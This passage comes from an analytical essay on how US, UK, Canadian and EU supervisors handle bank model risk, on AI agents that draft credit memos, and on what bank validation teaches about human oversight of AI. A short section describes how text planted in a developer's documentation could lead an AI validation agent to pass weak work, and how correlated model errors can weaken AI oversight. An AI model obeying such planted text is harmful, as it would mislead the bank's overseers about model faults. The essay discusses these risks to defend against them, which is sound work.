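Criticism in Congress has focused on the higher bar for findings. In February 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, and four other senators asked the OCC and FDIC to withdraw their proposal (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren, Reed, Van Hollen, Whitehouse, Blumenthal Call On OCC and FDIC*, 2026). They argued that examiners would have to ignore unlikely but catastrophic risks and wait until harm was evident (American Banker, *Warren targets narrowed bank risk oversight proposal*). The committee's top Democrat renewed the demand in October, citing risks from AI (Law360, *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). The campaign group Better Markets had already made a broader criticism in *Key Questions Congress Should Ask the Banking Regulators*, in which Basil (2025) accused the heads of the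 three agencies of dismantling supervision.

State supervisors, concerned about inconsistency, asked the OCC and FDIC to wait for the Federal Reserve, but neither agency did. As Crowell & Moring point out, New York's financial regulator has not announced any change to its practice, so a state examiner may write a formal finding about a problem that a federal examiner records as an observation.

Some of the 36 comments the OCC and FDIC received on their rule argued that weak policies and procedures are an early sign of financial trouble. In the final rule, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), the agencies replied that these commenters had not demonstrated the link and that it did not match their supervisory experience. The agencies could be right, but nearly all of that experience is in confidential files, so an outside critic has little chance of proving the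 link or checking the agencies' reply.

The agencies also cited the failure of Silicon Valley Bank as a reason to concentrate on material financial risks. The failure supports their critics just as well, because supervisors noticed weaknesses in the bank's interest-rate risk management from 2020 but issued no formal finding about them until November 2022, about four months before the bank failed.

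The rule separates financial risk from process, which is sensible for many problems but works less well when conditions change. If a bank fails to compare its forecasts with defaults, that counts as only a lapse in process until the defaults occur, and by then the bank has made another year of loans. The senators seem to have the better argument on this point. Much will depend on how examiners interpret "reasonably foreseeable", and the rule has been in effect only since November.

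### Britain, Canada and the European Union

Other countries have kept more detailed requirements, though they apply them to different banks and models.

| Rules | Scope | How they bind | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, SR 11-7 | All supervised banks, as appropriate to size | Guidance that examiners used when writing findings | Replaced on 17 April 2026 |
| United States, SR 26-2 | Mainly banks above $30 billion | Guidance; examiners need evidence of material harm or a violation of law | Current since 17 April 2026 |
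| Britain, SS1/23 | All models at banks with permission to use internal models for capital | Supervisory expectations, with a named senior manager responsible | Current since 17 May 2024 |
| Canada, Guideline E-23 | All models at federally regulated banks and insurers | Supervisory guideline | Final text September 2025; takes effect 1 May 2027 |
| EU, Capital Requirements Regulation | Internal models used to calculate capital | Law; a bank needs permission to use a model | In force |

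In Britain, the PRA set out its expectations in SS1/23, whose principles also govern overlays. It published the statement in May 2023 and gave banks a year to prepare. SS1/23 is not a rulebook either, but a bank has to assess itself against the principles every year and plan how to fix any gaps. It also has to name a senior manager with overall responsibility for model risk, whom the PRA can hold personally to account if the bank falls short.

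Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), has had model risk guidance for deposit-taking institutions since 2017. Its new Guideline E-23 extends to insurers and covers AI. OSFI expects institutions to keep an inventory of their models, rate each one by risk and manage it from design to retirement. A guideline is not a statute, but OSFI can factor poor compliance into an institution's risk rating and supervise the institution more closely.

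The European Union regulates fewer models than the United States does, but more strictly. Under its Capital Requirements Regulation, a bank may use its own model to calculate credit-risk capital only after the supervisor has approved it. The bank must then regularly compare actual default rates with the forecast for each grade, and analyse the reasons if they fall outside the expected range. It must also document every override of a grade and analyse how the overridden loans perform. For these models, European law therefore still requires the evidence about human judgment that the American agencies dropped from their guidance in April. The regulation doesn't impose the same duties on a model that a bank uses only to set prices or detect fraud.

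The ECB, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, explains how it interprets these legally binding requirements in its guide to internal models, last revised in July 2025. The guide itself isn't binding. If the ECB finds a serious fault in a model, it can withdraw permission to use the model, restrict its use or add to the capital requirement until the bank fixes the fault. For example, if a model produces €10 billion of risk-weighted assets and the ECB adds 10% to that figure, the bank needs another €80 million of capital at the 8% minimum.

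### What the ECB found in approved models

The ECB also ran the largest public test of models that had already passed internal review, the Targeted Review of Internal Models (TRIM). It set up TRIM partly because banks with similar loans were reporting very different capital requirements. Its inspectors carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, mostly between 2017 and 2019. Supervisors had already approved every model in the review, and the law required banks to validate them independently.

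In April 2021, the ECB reported that its inspectors had made more than 5,800 findings, an average of 29 per investigation. It rated about 30% of them as severe, or almost nine per investigation. The resulting decisions raised risk-weighted assets for the models under review by about 12%, or €275 billion. At the 8% minimum capital requirement, that corresponds to €22 billion of capital. The ECB still concluded that banks could keep using internal models once they had corrected the faults.

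These results reflect poorly on the banks' validators and on the national supervisors who had approved most of the models. But not every finding was a mistake that someone had missed, because national supervisors had interpreted the same law differently and the ECB was imposing a single interpretation. A bank could receive a finding even if its validators had done everything its national supervisor asked.

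The 12% increase in capital requirements suggests that the models tended to understate risk, as one would expect if their users objected only to errors that cost them money. If the errors had been random, correcting them would have raised some requirements and lowered others, with a total effect close to zero. But the ECB's temporary additions to capital can only raise requirements, so part of the increase would have occurred even with random errors.

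TRIM shows that serious faults can remain in a model for years despite independent validation that the law requires and supervisors examine. The faults were in the design, data or calibration, where a validator can look for them without waiting for new defaults. TRIM did not test whether banks noticed changed conditions in time.

### Stress tests and the Federal Reserve's own models

In the United States, the Federal Reserve's annual stress tests made its judgments of banks' modeling unusually public. From 2011, large banks had to submit plans showing that they could survive a severe recession and still pay their planned dividends. The Federal Reserve ran its own models, but it also assessed how each bank had forecast its losses. It could reject a plan for weak methods even if the bank had enough capital, though it ended most such rejections in 2019.

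In 2014 the Federal Reserve objected to Citigroup's capital plan, even though the bank stayed above the minimum capital ratios in the Fed's severe scenario. The Fed objected because of weaknesses in Citigroup's ability to forecast revenue and losses in important parts of its global operations. It also doubted that the bank's own scenarios covered all its risks. Citigroup had planned to buy back $6.4 billion of shares but had to stay with its existing $1.2 billion programme.

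The Federal Reserve rejected four of thirty plans for qualitative reasons that year. In rejecting the plans of HSBC's and Royal Bank of Scotland's American businesses, it also cited how they estimated revenue and losses, while the weaknesses it found at Santander's were more general. It rejected the plan of Deutsche Bank's American trust business in 2015, partly because of its loss and revenue forecasts, and that of the bank's larger American holding company in 2018, partly for similar reasons.

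No bank failed the stress tests in 2017. Banks had spent heavily on their models and may well have improved them, but they also had several years to learn what examiners wanted to see. The earlier objections show that outsiders could find important weaknesses in forecasts that a bank's own reviewers and board had accepted. Whether the banks' revised forecasts would have been more accurate is unknown, because the hypothetical recession never took place.

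The Federal Reserve also had problems with its own models that a bank examiner would have recognised, even though it had written the guidance on avoiding them. A separate group validates the models it uses in the stress tests, and in October 2015 the Fed's inspector general reported that this group had staffing problems and depended too much on a few key people. Some models changed late in the annual cycle, when validators had little time left to review them. The inspector general also called for better handling of the limitations that validators encountered during their reviews, and for a better model inventory.

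In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed opening its stress-test models and scenarios to public comment, which would let outsiders challenge them more directly. Bank trade groups welcomed the proposal but asked for further changes, according to FindKnowDo's *Trade Groups Urge Fed to Revise Stress Test Framework*. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, want the Federal Reserve to withdraw its proposals and overhaul the models, according to the Senate Banking Committee (2026). They say Wall Street has long tried to weaken the tests so that it can hold less capital.

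Publishing the Federal Reserve's loss models lets many skilled bank employees check them for mistakes. But like lending managers reviewing a scorecard, these employees have little reason to report errors in their favour, so the Federal Reserve will also need other critics.

### Why public evidence leans towards failures

Federal rules generally forbid a bank to disclose what its examiners have found. This secrecy is useful because a bank may be more open with an examiner who keeps its problems private, and because news of a serious finding could start a run. But outsiders therefore learn the details mainly after a disaster. The London Whale losses led to a Senate investigation, the Federal Reserve published its supervisory files on Silicon Valley Bank after the bank failed, and examiners' findings about TD Bank came out in a criminal case.

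Successes usually leave no such record. For example, nobody writes a report about the losses a bank avoids when a validator notices that a scorecard is out of date and the bank tightens its lending.

Suppose changed conditions make 100 bank models unreliable. Staff catch 90 in time, the other ten cause losses, and five of those losses are large enough to become public. An outsider sees only those five failures. The public record would look the same if only ten models had become unreliable and staff had caught none. The outsider can't distinguish a 90% success rate from zero without knowing how many models became unreliable, and no supervisor publishes that number.

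Published supervisory totals are hard to compare over time. About 80% of American banks with more than $100 billion in assets counted as well managed in the Federal Reserve's latest supervision report, up sharply from 2024, according to *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* (Campbell, 2026). But the Federal Reserve changed its rating system in the meantime, so the increase doesn't show that management improved. It has also told examiners to give less priority to procedural and documentation shortcomings, according to its *Supervision and Regulation Report* (2026), so the number of matters requiring attention (MRAs) could fall even if banks' models are no better.

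A review like TRIM is less prone to this bias, because the ECB inspected many models that had caused no public loss and then published the overall results. American supervisors have a similar tool, the "horizontal review", which examines the same subject at several banks. They share the results confidentially with the banks that took part. In April 2026, Guynn and Williams told staff responsible for the largest banks to stop conducting these reviews unless a senior official decides that the benefits outweigh the costs.

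## Machine learning, generative AI and agents inside banks

The people who check the invented bank's scorecard can rely on it to do one job, stay the same until somebody changes it, and give the same applicant the same score every time. They also know that each borrower will eventually repay or default. Banks have started to use AI systems for which little of this is true, and the federal guidance on model risk does not cover the newest of them.

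Conventional machine learning causes much less trouble. If the developer replaces the scorecard's regression with a method that adds up the results of several hundred small decision trees, the validator can no longer read the model as a table of points and has a harder time judging whether the design makes sense. But the bank can still freeze the model, run it again on the same applicants and compare its forecasts with defaults. SR 26-2 applies to models like this, as the OCC confirmed in November 2026. It doesn't apply to generative AI, which produces text and other content, or to agentic AI, which carries out tasks by operating other software.

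### An agent that drafts credit memos

Suppose the bank starts lending to small businesses and buys an agent to draft its credit memos. Each memo describes a borrower's finances, collateral and risks, and recommends approving the loan, refusing it or referring it to a committee. A credit officer then decides. The agent is a large language model connected to the bank's files, a credit bureau and the scorecard. It drafts eight memos a day, or about 2,000 a year.

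Banks can buy such tools from suppliers they already use. FIS, a large supplier of banking software, announced in May 2026 that it was working with the AI company Anthropic on an agent for money-laundering investigations and planned to move into credit decisions later. Its competitor Fiserv announced a collaboration with OpenAI ten days later, according to the newsletter writer Meghji.

A scorecard can only produce a score, so its purpose is fixed, but the memo agent will attempt almost any written task. Officers may start asking it to draft refusal letters or judge whether a borrower has broken the terms of a loan, and nobody will have tested it for either. This would have counted as misuse under the 2011 guidance, and it is easier to do with the agent than with a scorecard.

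The agent can also change without any action by the bank, because its vendor can replace the underlying language model. Most of the bank's monitoring is designed to detect changes in customers while the model stays fixed. If the model changed and the customers stayed the same, the population stability index (PSI) would not move.

The bank can deal with this by keeping a fixed set of old applications and running them through each new version. Suppose it keeps 200, and the old version makes a serious mistake in 10 of the memos and the new version in 18. If these were two separate samples, the difference could easily be luck. But because the applications are the same, the bank can count how many memos changed. Suppose the new version corrected two mistakes and introduced ten. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time.

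### Testing a model that gives different answers

That comparison is complicated because the same version may give a different answer when the bank runs it again. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026), Garcia-Lorite and Merino, who work at the Spanish bank BBVA and the insurer VidaCaixa, propose a way to measure this variation. They treat each response as one draw from a distribution. The tester fixes the request and settings, runs the task many times with no memory of earlier runs, groups answers that mean the same thing, and counts them.

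Suppose the bank submits one bakery's application 100 times, and the agent recommends approval 70 times, refusal 20 times and referral 10 times. A validator who had run it only once would probably have recorded "approve" without learning that the recommendation varies.

The validator then tests sensitivity by rewording the request without changing its meaning, and the counts become 55, 25 and 20. Garcia-Lorite and Merino measure the change by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. Here it is half of 15 + 5 + 10, or 15 percentage points. Two batches of 100 runs would typically differ by six or seven points by chance, so the wording probably matters, but the bank should run more tests before relying on the exact figure.

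The same method can test for discrimination. The validator adds the owner's age or ethnicity to the file and checks whether the recommendations change. The method can also estimate the cost of errors, by multiplying how often each wrong answer occurs by what it would cost. It is much less likely to catch rare mistakes. If the agent invents a guarantor once in 1,000 runs, there is a 90% chance that 100 runs will not show it. A validator also cannot try every way an officer might phrase a request.

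Some standard validation techniques seem to apply to AI models, although an essay published by the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) argues that none do and that "evals", tests of how a system performs on chosen tasks, suit these models better. Rewording a request to see how the output changes is a form of sensitivity analysis, and running two versions on the same files is close to the parallel run that supervisors recommended in 2011. Comparing forecasts with outcomes is harder to adapt to them.

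### What the bank can't see and can't count

Vendors have long kept their code secret, and with a language model the bank usually doesn't know what text the vendor trained it on either. This undermines back-testing, because the training text may describe the test period. If an agent drafts a memo on a retailer as of 2022, and the training text covered the retailer's 2023 bankruptcy, a pessimistic memo isn't evidence of good judgment. The problem is smaller for companies that never appear in the news, such as a local bakery.

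The memo also has no outcome of its own, so the bank would have to look at loan defaults instead. The bank makes 1,000 of these loans a year and expects 40 of them (4%) to default. If bad memos push the default rate to 4.5%, the bank will see about 45 defaults. Chance alone moves the count by about six from year to year, so even after waiting a year, the bank could hardly tell whether the memos had made a difference.

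A bank can learn something sooner by checking facts. Suppose staff compare 50 memos, each containing 20 figures, with the original documents and find that 15 of the 1,000 figures are wrong. This 1.5% error rate is useful for comparing versions, but it doesn't measure omissions. A memo can have every figure right and still fail to mention that the borrower's main customer is about to close.

The officers would sometimes catch such an omission. The bank can track how often and why officers change the recommendation, as it would with scorecard overrides, but only if it keeps each unedited draft as well as the finished memo.

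An agent might do better than a scorecard when conditions change. It can use news of a factory closure as soon as it appears, while the scorecard's output changes only after borrowers miss payments. But the agent could also misread the news, or give too much weight to conditions that were normal when the vendor trained it. Without a count of the agent's correct and false warnings, the bank would have little basis for deciding how far to trust them.

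### What SR 26-2 leaves out

In a footnote to SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC call generative and agentic AI "novel and rapidly evolving" and exclude them from the guidance. *SR 26-2 lands*, a blog post by the vendor Roval AI, cites a further sentence saying that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover. According to FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, the agencies also said they planned to request information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents.

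SR 26-2 covers only part of the memo process. It covers how the bank validates the scorecard's 12% default probability, but not how the bank checks the agent's description of the borrower as a "moderate risk with a loyal customer base". That description may influence the officer more than the number does.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued as Bulletin 2026-54 on 4 November, gives examiners a way to review the systems that SR 26-2 excludes. Following an executive order that autumn, the agency now calls artificial intelligence "super intelligence", a term that includes ordinary software. The OCC prepared the document with AI assistance, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

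The framework has sixteen components, from data governance to cybersecurity. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting.

A formula in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) shows why. Lenders calculate expected loss as the probability of default times the share of the loan lost times the amount owed. Nagaraj and Lee, who work in the Federal Reserve System but give their own views, replace these with the probability of a harmful action, its severity, and its "blast radius", or how much it can reach. Suppose a payments agent fails once in 10,000 actions, and each failure costs $5,000 at each of 100 accounts. Its expected harm is $50 per action.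 If the memo agent fails once in 100 memos and each failure costs $1,000 on one loan, its expected harm is $10 per memo, a fifth as much even though it fails 100 times as often.

The OCC distinguishes between a human in the loop and a human on the loop. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that a human in the loop reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it. A human on the loop monitors the system as it works and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The credit officer who decides on each memo is in the loop.

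Suppose the bank later lets the agent extend 60 overdrafts an hour by itself, while an employee checks a dashboard every two hours. A fault can then affect 120 customers before anyone sees it. If only the technology department can switch the agent off, the employee has formal authority to intervene but no practical way to do so.

Nagaraj and Lee prove that monitoring cannot reduce the harm from irreversible actions, so only prevention helps. The result depends heavily on their assumption that review can't intercept such an action. This assumption is fair when a person monitors completed payments, but requiring an officer to approve a payment before it is sent is already a form of prevention.

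The framework suggests that a bank match its monitoring measures and thresholds to the consequences, autonomy, variability and rate of change of each use. Morrison Foerster adds that monitoring may cover rare events as well as average performance. For example, suppose the memo agent uses another company's accounts in one memo in 1,000, or about two of the 2,000 memos it writes each year. If staff check 600 memos, there is a 49% chance that they miss both errors, and the average error rate will look fine.

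The framework treats independent challenge as a matter of degree and lists it with internal audit among the components that provide evidence that controls still work. The OCC thinks more serious uses may warrant more independent validation. But a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks to the use, based partly on how often the model changes and how much the bank depends on a vendor. This flexibility makes sense for a low-stakes drafting tool. It also gives a bank room to argue that it can't independently validate an agent because the vendor updates it every month, even though frequent updates are a reason to test more.

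The OCC's framework for examiners sets no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Examiners may not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks don't need a separate risk appetite for it. Still, banks have a reason to prepare answers to the questions they know examiners may ask. They typically follow such documents closely, as Schroeder (2026) points out in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*.

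### State and foreign supervisors

State supervisors acted before federal regulators. On 16 September 2026, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released a guide for examiners who review AI at state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank firms, such as some lenders, according to the Targeted News Service. The guide covers generative AI, which federal model-risk guidance leaves out, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026).

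The guide lists questions examiners may ask and documents they may request, and it gives a way to sort AI uses into risk tiers. States supervise about 79% of American banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). Most of these banks are small, and the biggest banks have national charters, so the OCC's framework probably affects a larger share of bank assets.

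Federal and state examiners also have an AI lexicon and a risk management framework for financial services from the Treasury. The Treasury published them in February 2026 as the first two of six planned resources, according to *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks* (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026).

Britain's SS1/23 includes methods with qualitative outputs in its definition of a model and has no exclusion like the American one. An agent that drafts memos can therefore count as a model at banks subject to SS1/23. Canada's new Guideline E-23 also includes AI and machine learning in its definition. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore instead proposed separate guidelines on AI risk. These would apply to all financial institutions and cover generative AI and agents, with controls that depend on the risk of each use.

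The European Union's AI Act classifies the assessment of people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use of AI. This would include an agent that assesses consumers, but probably not one that drafts memos only about companies, even if both are the same product.

### Does the exclusion leave a gap?

Those who see no serious gap point to the duties and powers that remain. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Philadelphia Fed, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners have tools to make sure these systems operate safely, even though the federal guidance does not set rules. The OCC similarly holds that AI can add to credit, compliance or operational risk, all of which a bank must already control.

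State attorneys general warned Congress in September 2026 that AI threatens the financial system. According to Pape (2026), the banking agencies have spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, and the attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach.

Michael Hsu, who ran the OCC for nearly four years, argues that banks can't simply fit AI into old categories such as model risk, software or vendor risk, according to StationLM's *Banks Can't Wait on AI, Former OCC Chief Hsu Says*, a summary of a podcast interview. But he also worries that banks and regulators are moving too slowly, and thinks that waiting can itself be imprudent.

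Practitioners mostly agree that banks remain responsible but disagree about how much help banks have. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion piece in American Banker, argues that banks should build their programmes around the risk, not the footnote. Another opinion piece there, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, asks whether a bank could name the individual accountable for each agent in its critical processes without first making a phone call. At the invented bank, the head of lending, the technology department and the vendor might each name one of the others.

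The FINOS blogger had twice assumed in writing that SR 11-7 covered generative AI, and had to correct this after April. The exclusion of generative AI probably matters most to validators. A validator who wants to delay the vendor's updates until the bank has rerun its 200 test files can no longer cite the 2011 guidance, only a framework that by its own terms sets no expectations.

Harker is right that examiners can still investigate, but they have more trouble insisting on a remedy because a few weak memos would not meet the OCC and FDIC's new test for a formal finding. The gap between investigating a problem and getting it fixed is widest at banks where validators already had little influence.

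### Using AI to validate models

Banks can also use AI to help validate the models that SR 26-2 still covers. An agent could read a developer's submission, run tests and draft findings, but its contribution is hard to measure. Suppose a bank puts its model files into a database, adds automated tests and gives its validators an agent, all in the same year, and the average validation falls from 100 hours to 60. The database and the tests might have saved 35 of those 40 hours, but the bank will be tempted to credit the agent with all of them.

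*Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) proposes a way to distinguish what an AI agent adds from what ordinary automation adds. The bank first compares its current practice with a workflow that has organised evidence and automated tests but no AI. It then holds that workflow constant and adds one task for an agent. The agent gets credit for detection only if it finds faults that the automated tests had not already reported. People keep the power to approve models, judge how severe findings are and close findings.

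To try out the scoring, Ahmadi Achachlouei built six versions of an artificial credit scorecard containing five faults. In one, the software gives borrowers with high credit utilisation the wrong weight. A borrower's default probability falls from 15.7% to 7.2% and the score rises from 536 to 561, above the cut-off of 550, so the bank approves a loan it should have refused. The automated tests catch this and two other faults.

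They miss the remaining two. In one, the developer describes the model's forecasts as acceptable, but one group of borrowers had 45 defaults when 20 were expected. In the other, the developer's study of an input based on where borrowers live omits the evidence needed to tell whether the input disadvantages some groups. The files also contain 14 harmless differences, such as two ways of coding the same value, to catch a validator that objects to everything.

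No AI agent took part. Ahmadi Achachlouei scored five scripted "validators", each programmed to behave in a particular way.

| Scripted behaviour | Cases judged correctly | Faults found | Faults found beyond the automated tests | Other problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal answers | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 | None |
| Repeats the test report | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | None |
| Escalates every case | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 12 unnecessary actions |
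| Reports harmless differences | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 9 of 14 false alarms |
| Trusts the developer | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | Endorses all 3 false statements |

On the usual measures, the four flawed scripts look identical and moderately useful, though all three faults credited to them came from the automated tests. This is good evidence that the usual measures can mislead, but it is not evidence of how well a real agent would do.

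After the first round, Ahmadi Achachlouei added an automated check that compares expected with actual defaults in each group of borrowers. The check caught the fault in the group with 45 defaults. The score of the script that only repeats the test report then rose to 5 of 6 cases and 4 of 5 faults, although the script itself had not changed. An agent deserves credit for first discovering a fault of this kind, but the bank can then find it with a few lines of ordinary code.

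The scheme also asks whether the agent is worth its cost. Let *C* be the fixed cost, *N* the number of validations, *c* the extra cost of each one and *r* the hourly cost of staff. The hours saved per validation must exceed

*h* = (*C*/*N* + *c*) / *r*

If an agent has a fixed cost of $100,000 and adds $100 per validation, and staff cost $150 an hour, a bank that validates 20 models has to save 34 staff hours on each to break even. A bank that validates 50 models has to save 14 hours on each. These savings must be net of the time people spend checking the agent's work and answering its questions.

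Earlier versions of this evaluation contained nine defects but passed all their own checks. In one version, the program that compared two models never ran the model it was supposed to test, so every comparison passed. AI-assisted reviews led by the author found the defects. This is some evidence for using AI as a reviewer, and stronger evidence against trusting a test suite just because every test passes.

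A planned pilot will give a real agent 24 submissions based on 12 separate cases, and two human validators will score the results without knowing which came from the agent. The pilot can show whether the method is workable, but it is too small to show that an agent is safe. Even with no failures in 12 independent cases, the true failure rate could be as high as 22% at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1% at the same confidence level would take 299 independent cases with no failures.

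### When developer and validator use the same model

A lending department that chooses and configures the validation agent could make it lenient, even though an AI system, unlike a human validator, has no bonus at stake. The developer also writes much of what the agent reads, and a sentence in the documentation, whether planted deliberately or not, might lead the agent to treat a weak result as acceptable. For this reason, Ahmadi Achachlouei's design treats developers' records as evidence and never as instructions.

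Developers and validators can also make the same mistakes, and putting them in separate departments doesn't prevent this. Suppose developers at a large bank use an AI assistant to build 100 models, and ten have serious faults. If the validators' assistant misses 20% of faults, whatever their kind, two faulty models pass validation. But if both assistants run on the same language model, it has already missed the faults in all ten models once, so it may well miss them again in seven.

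To detect this, the bank would have to test the validators' assistant on faults that the developers' assistant had overlooked. If the faults were chosen at random, the validators' assistant would find 80% of them and look reliable.

Running the same model twice helps catch occasional mistakes. If an assistant makes a mistake in 20% of runs, a second run will usually get it right, and the validator can check where the two disagree. But if the assistant makes the mistake in 95% of runs, the second run will almost always repeat it, so comparing the two will rarely reveal it.

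*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models and found evidence that different models share mistakes too. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models each choosing at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when the models came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from misleading questions or errors in the answer key, and test questions differ greatly from a scorecard submission.

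*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports a related problem. Language models grading other models' answers favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own. A validation agent might therefore favour work by a similar assistant, even if nobody intended it.

A bank could still gain by using a different model as validator, even a weaker one. If the weaker model misses 40% of faults, and its misses are independent of the first model's, four of the ten bad models get through, compared with seven under the shared model. If the two models' errors are correlated, as Kim, Garg and colleagues' results suggest, more than four will get through, so the bank has to measure the benefit.

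Fixed tests don't depend on a language model's judgment, but they can also share errors. In Ahmadi Achachlouei's experiment, two separate programs calculated the same scores, but one author wrote both from the same specification, so a mistake in the specification would appear in both. Evidence that the developer never handled, such as repayment records taken directly from the loan system, gives a validator more independence.

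Many banks can also depend on the same model. Suppose 100 banks each use a different agent, and each agent independently has a 1% chance of failing badly in a given year. On average, one agent will fail each year, and the chance of ten or more failing in the same year is less than one in a million. If all 100 agents run on the same underlying model and fail only when it does, most years will have no failures, but about once a century all 100 will fail together.

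Nagaraj and Lee prove a general version of this, in which adding more agents never dilutes the risk they share. They conclude that supervisors should limit dependence on any single model in advance. Their paper uses only illustrative numbers and leaves open how much risk real agents share. But if one vendor's model drafts clearly better memos than the others, a bank that uses a worse one for the sake of diversity will accept more mistakes every day in return for protection against a rare event.

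## What carries over to human oversight of AI

When governments let an algorithm influence a serious decision, such as whether a defendant stays in jail before trial, they commonly require a person to make the final choice. They seldom require someone in a role like that of a bank's model validator, who may never see an individual case.

Some researchers want to borrow more from banking. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) takes principles written for banks, including continuing challenge by an independent validation team, and applies them to models in safety-critical work. (ALARP is the safety engineering standard of reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable".) *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) observes that developers of the most capable AI systems had adopted few of the methods that other industries have refined over decades. Banks did not always make their own methods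 work, as the London Whale losses showed, so each method needs to be tested separately before anyone copies it.

### Approving each decision or examining the record

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction, which in a bank would be the moment for an override. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, so an agency can comply by adding an official who approves everything. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, which generally means that the official can overrule the algorithm, understands it and does not rely on it too much.

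Green argues that most of the evidence is against all of these policies. People tend to defer to automated advice, even after training and instructions to check it. When they do depart from it, they usually do so in the wrong cases. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges often overruled recommendations to release defendants, and often treated black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. However, one evaluation found that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

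Oversight is difficult partly because a reviewer who is less accurate than an AI system can be wrong in most of their disagreements. For example, if a system that checks scans for a disease is wrong about 5% of patients, a radiologist is wrong about 10%, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree about 140 of every 1,000 patients. The radiologist will be right about only 45 of those. Overruling the system at every disagreement would double the number of errors from 50 to 100, and if the radiologist never overrules it, the review changes nothing. To help, the radiologist has to recognise which disagreements are the system's mistakes, and as Green says, judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one.

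The combined record is much easier to judge, as it was for the invented bank's loans. If the hospital later finds 100 errors in 1,000 scans instead of the usual 50, someone who can't read a scan can see that something has gone wrong.

The main difference between a bank validator and a person who approves each output is that the validator can find a wrong assumption and get the model changed, even while agreeing with nearly every individual prediction.

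Green also objects that a person in the loop tends to take the blame for decisions made higher up. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a facial recognition match, their chief blamed sloppy investigation and said the technology had not failed. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. In a bank, the owner of a scorecard with that error rate would have to defend its use before anyone relied on it.

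### Justifying an algorithm before anyone uses it

Green proposes reviewing an agency's decision to use an algorithm. The agency first has to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision it would be used for. It must rule out uses that no improvement in accuracy could make acceptable, and some critics include police facial recognition among these. It then considers how much the decision depends on individual circumstances and how well the algorithm has done in rigorous, public tests. An algorithm that has done well in those tests could make routine decisions largely alone, because too much human involvement might make them worse. People should keep making decisions that need a lot of discretion if the algorithm is untrustworthy.

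If the agency wants people and the algorithm to work together, it has to show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests running experiments first with ordinary volunteers and then with the officials who will use the system. This resembles Ahmadi Achachlouei's way of measuring what an AI validator adds. Finally, the public or an elected body has to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar rule for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use until the city council has held a public discussion and voted.

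In both Green and the 2011 guidance, frequent overrides are a sign of a problem with the model. If officials often have to reverse an algorithm, Green wants the agency to improve it or stop using it. But banks never had to show that loan officers could improve on a scorecard before letting them override it. They only had to track the results afterwards, and SR 26-2 no longer mentions this tracking.

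The weak point of Green's plan is that the agency writing the justification usually wants the algorithm. A city council can decide whether the police should have facial recognition, but it is unlikely to find a faulty sample in a technical appendix. A bank validator could find the sample but works in private and has no say on whether the public would accept the use, so an agency could reasonably have both review its algorithm.

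Green's evidence is about people judging single cases, so it does not show that institutional review works. The European Central Bank's inspectors found severe faults in bank models that had already been through institutional review. Moving the review to a higher level helps only if the reviewers are competent and somebody acts on what they find.

### When the AI is better at the task

Competence looks like the hardest condition to meet. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, had studied more than 30 of the most advanced systems by December 2025 and found that AI was matching or passing human experts in a growing number of fields.

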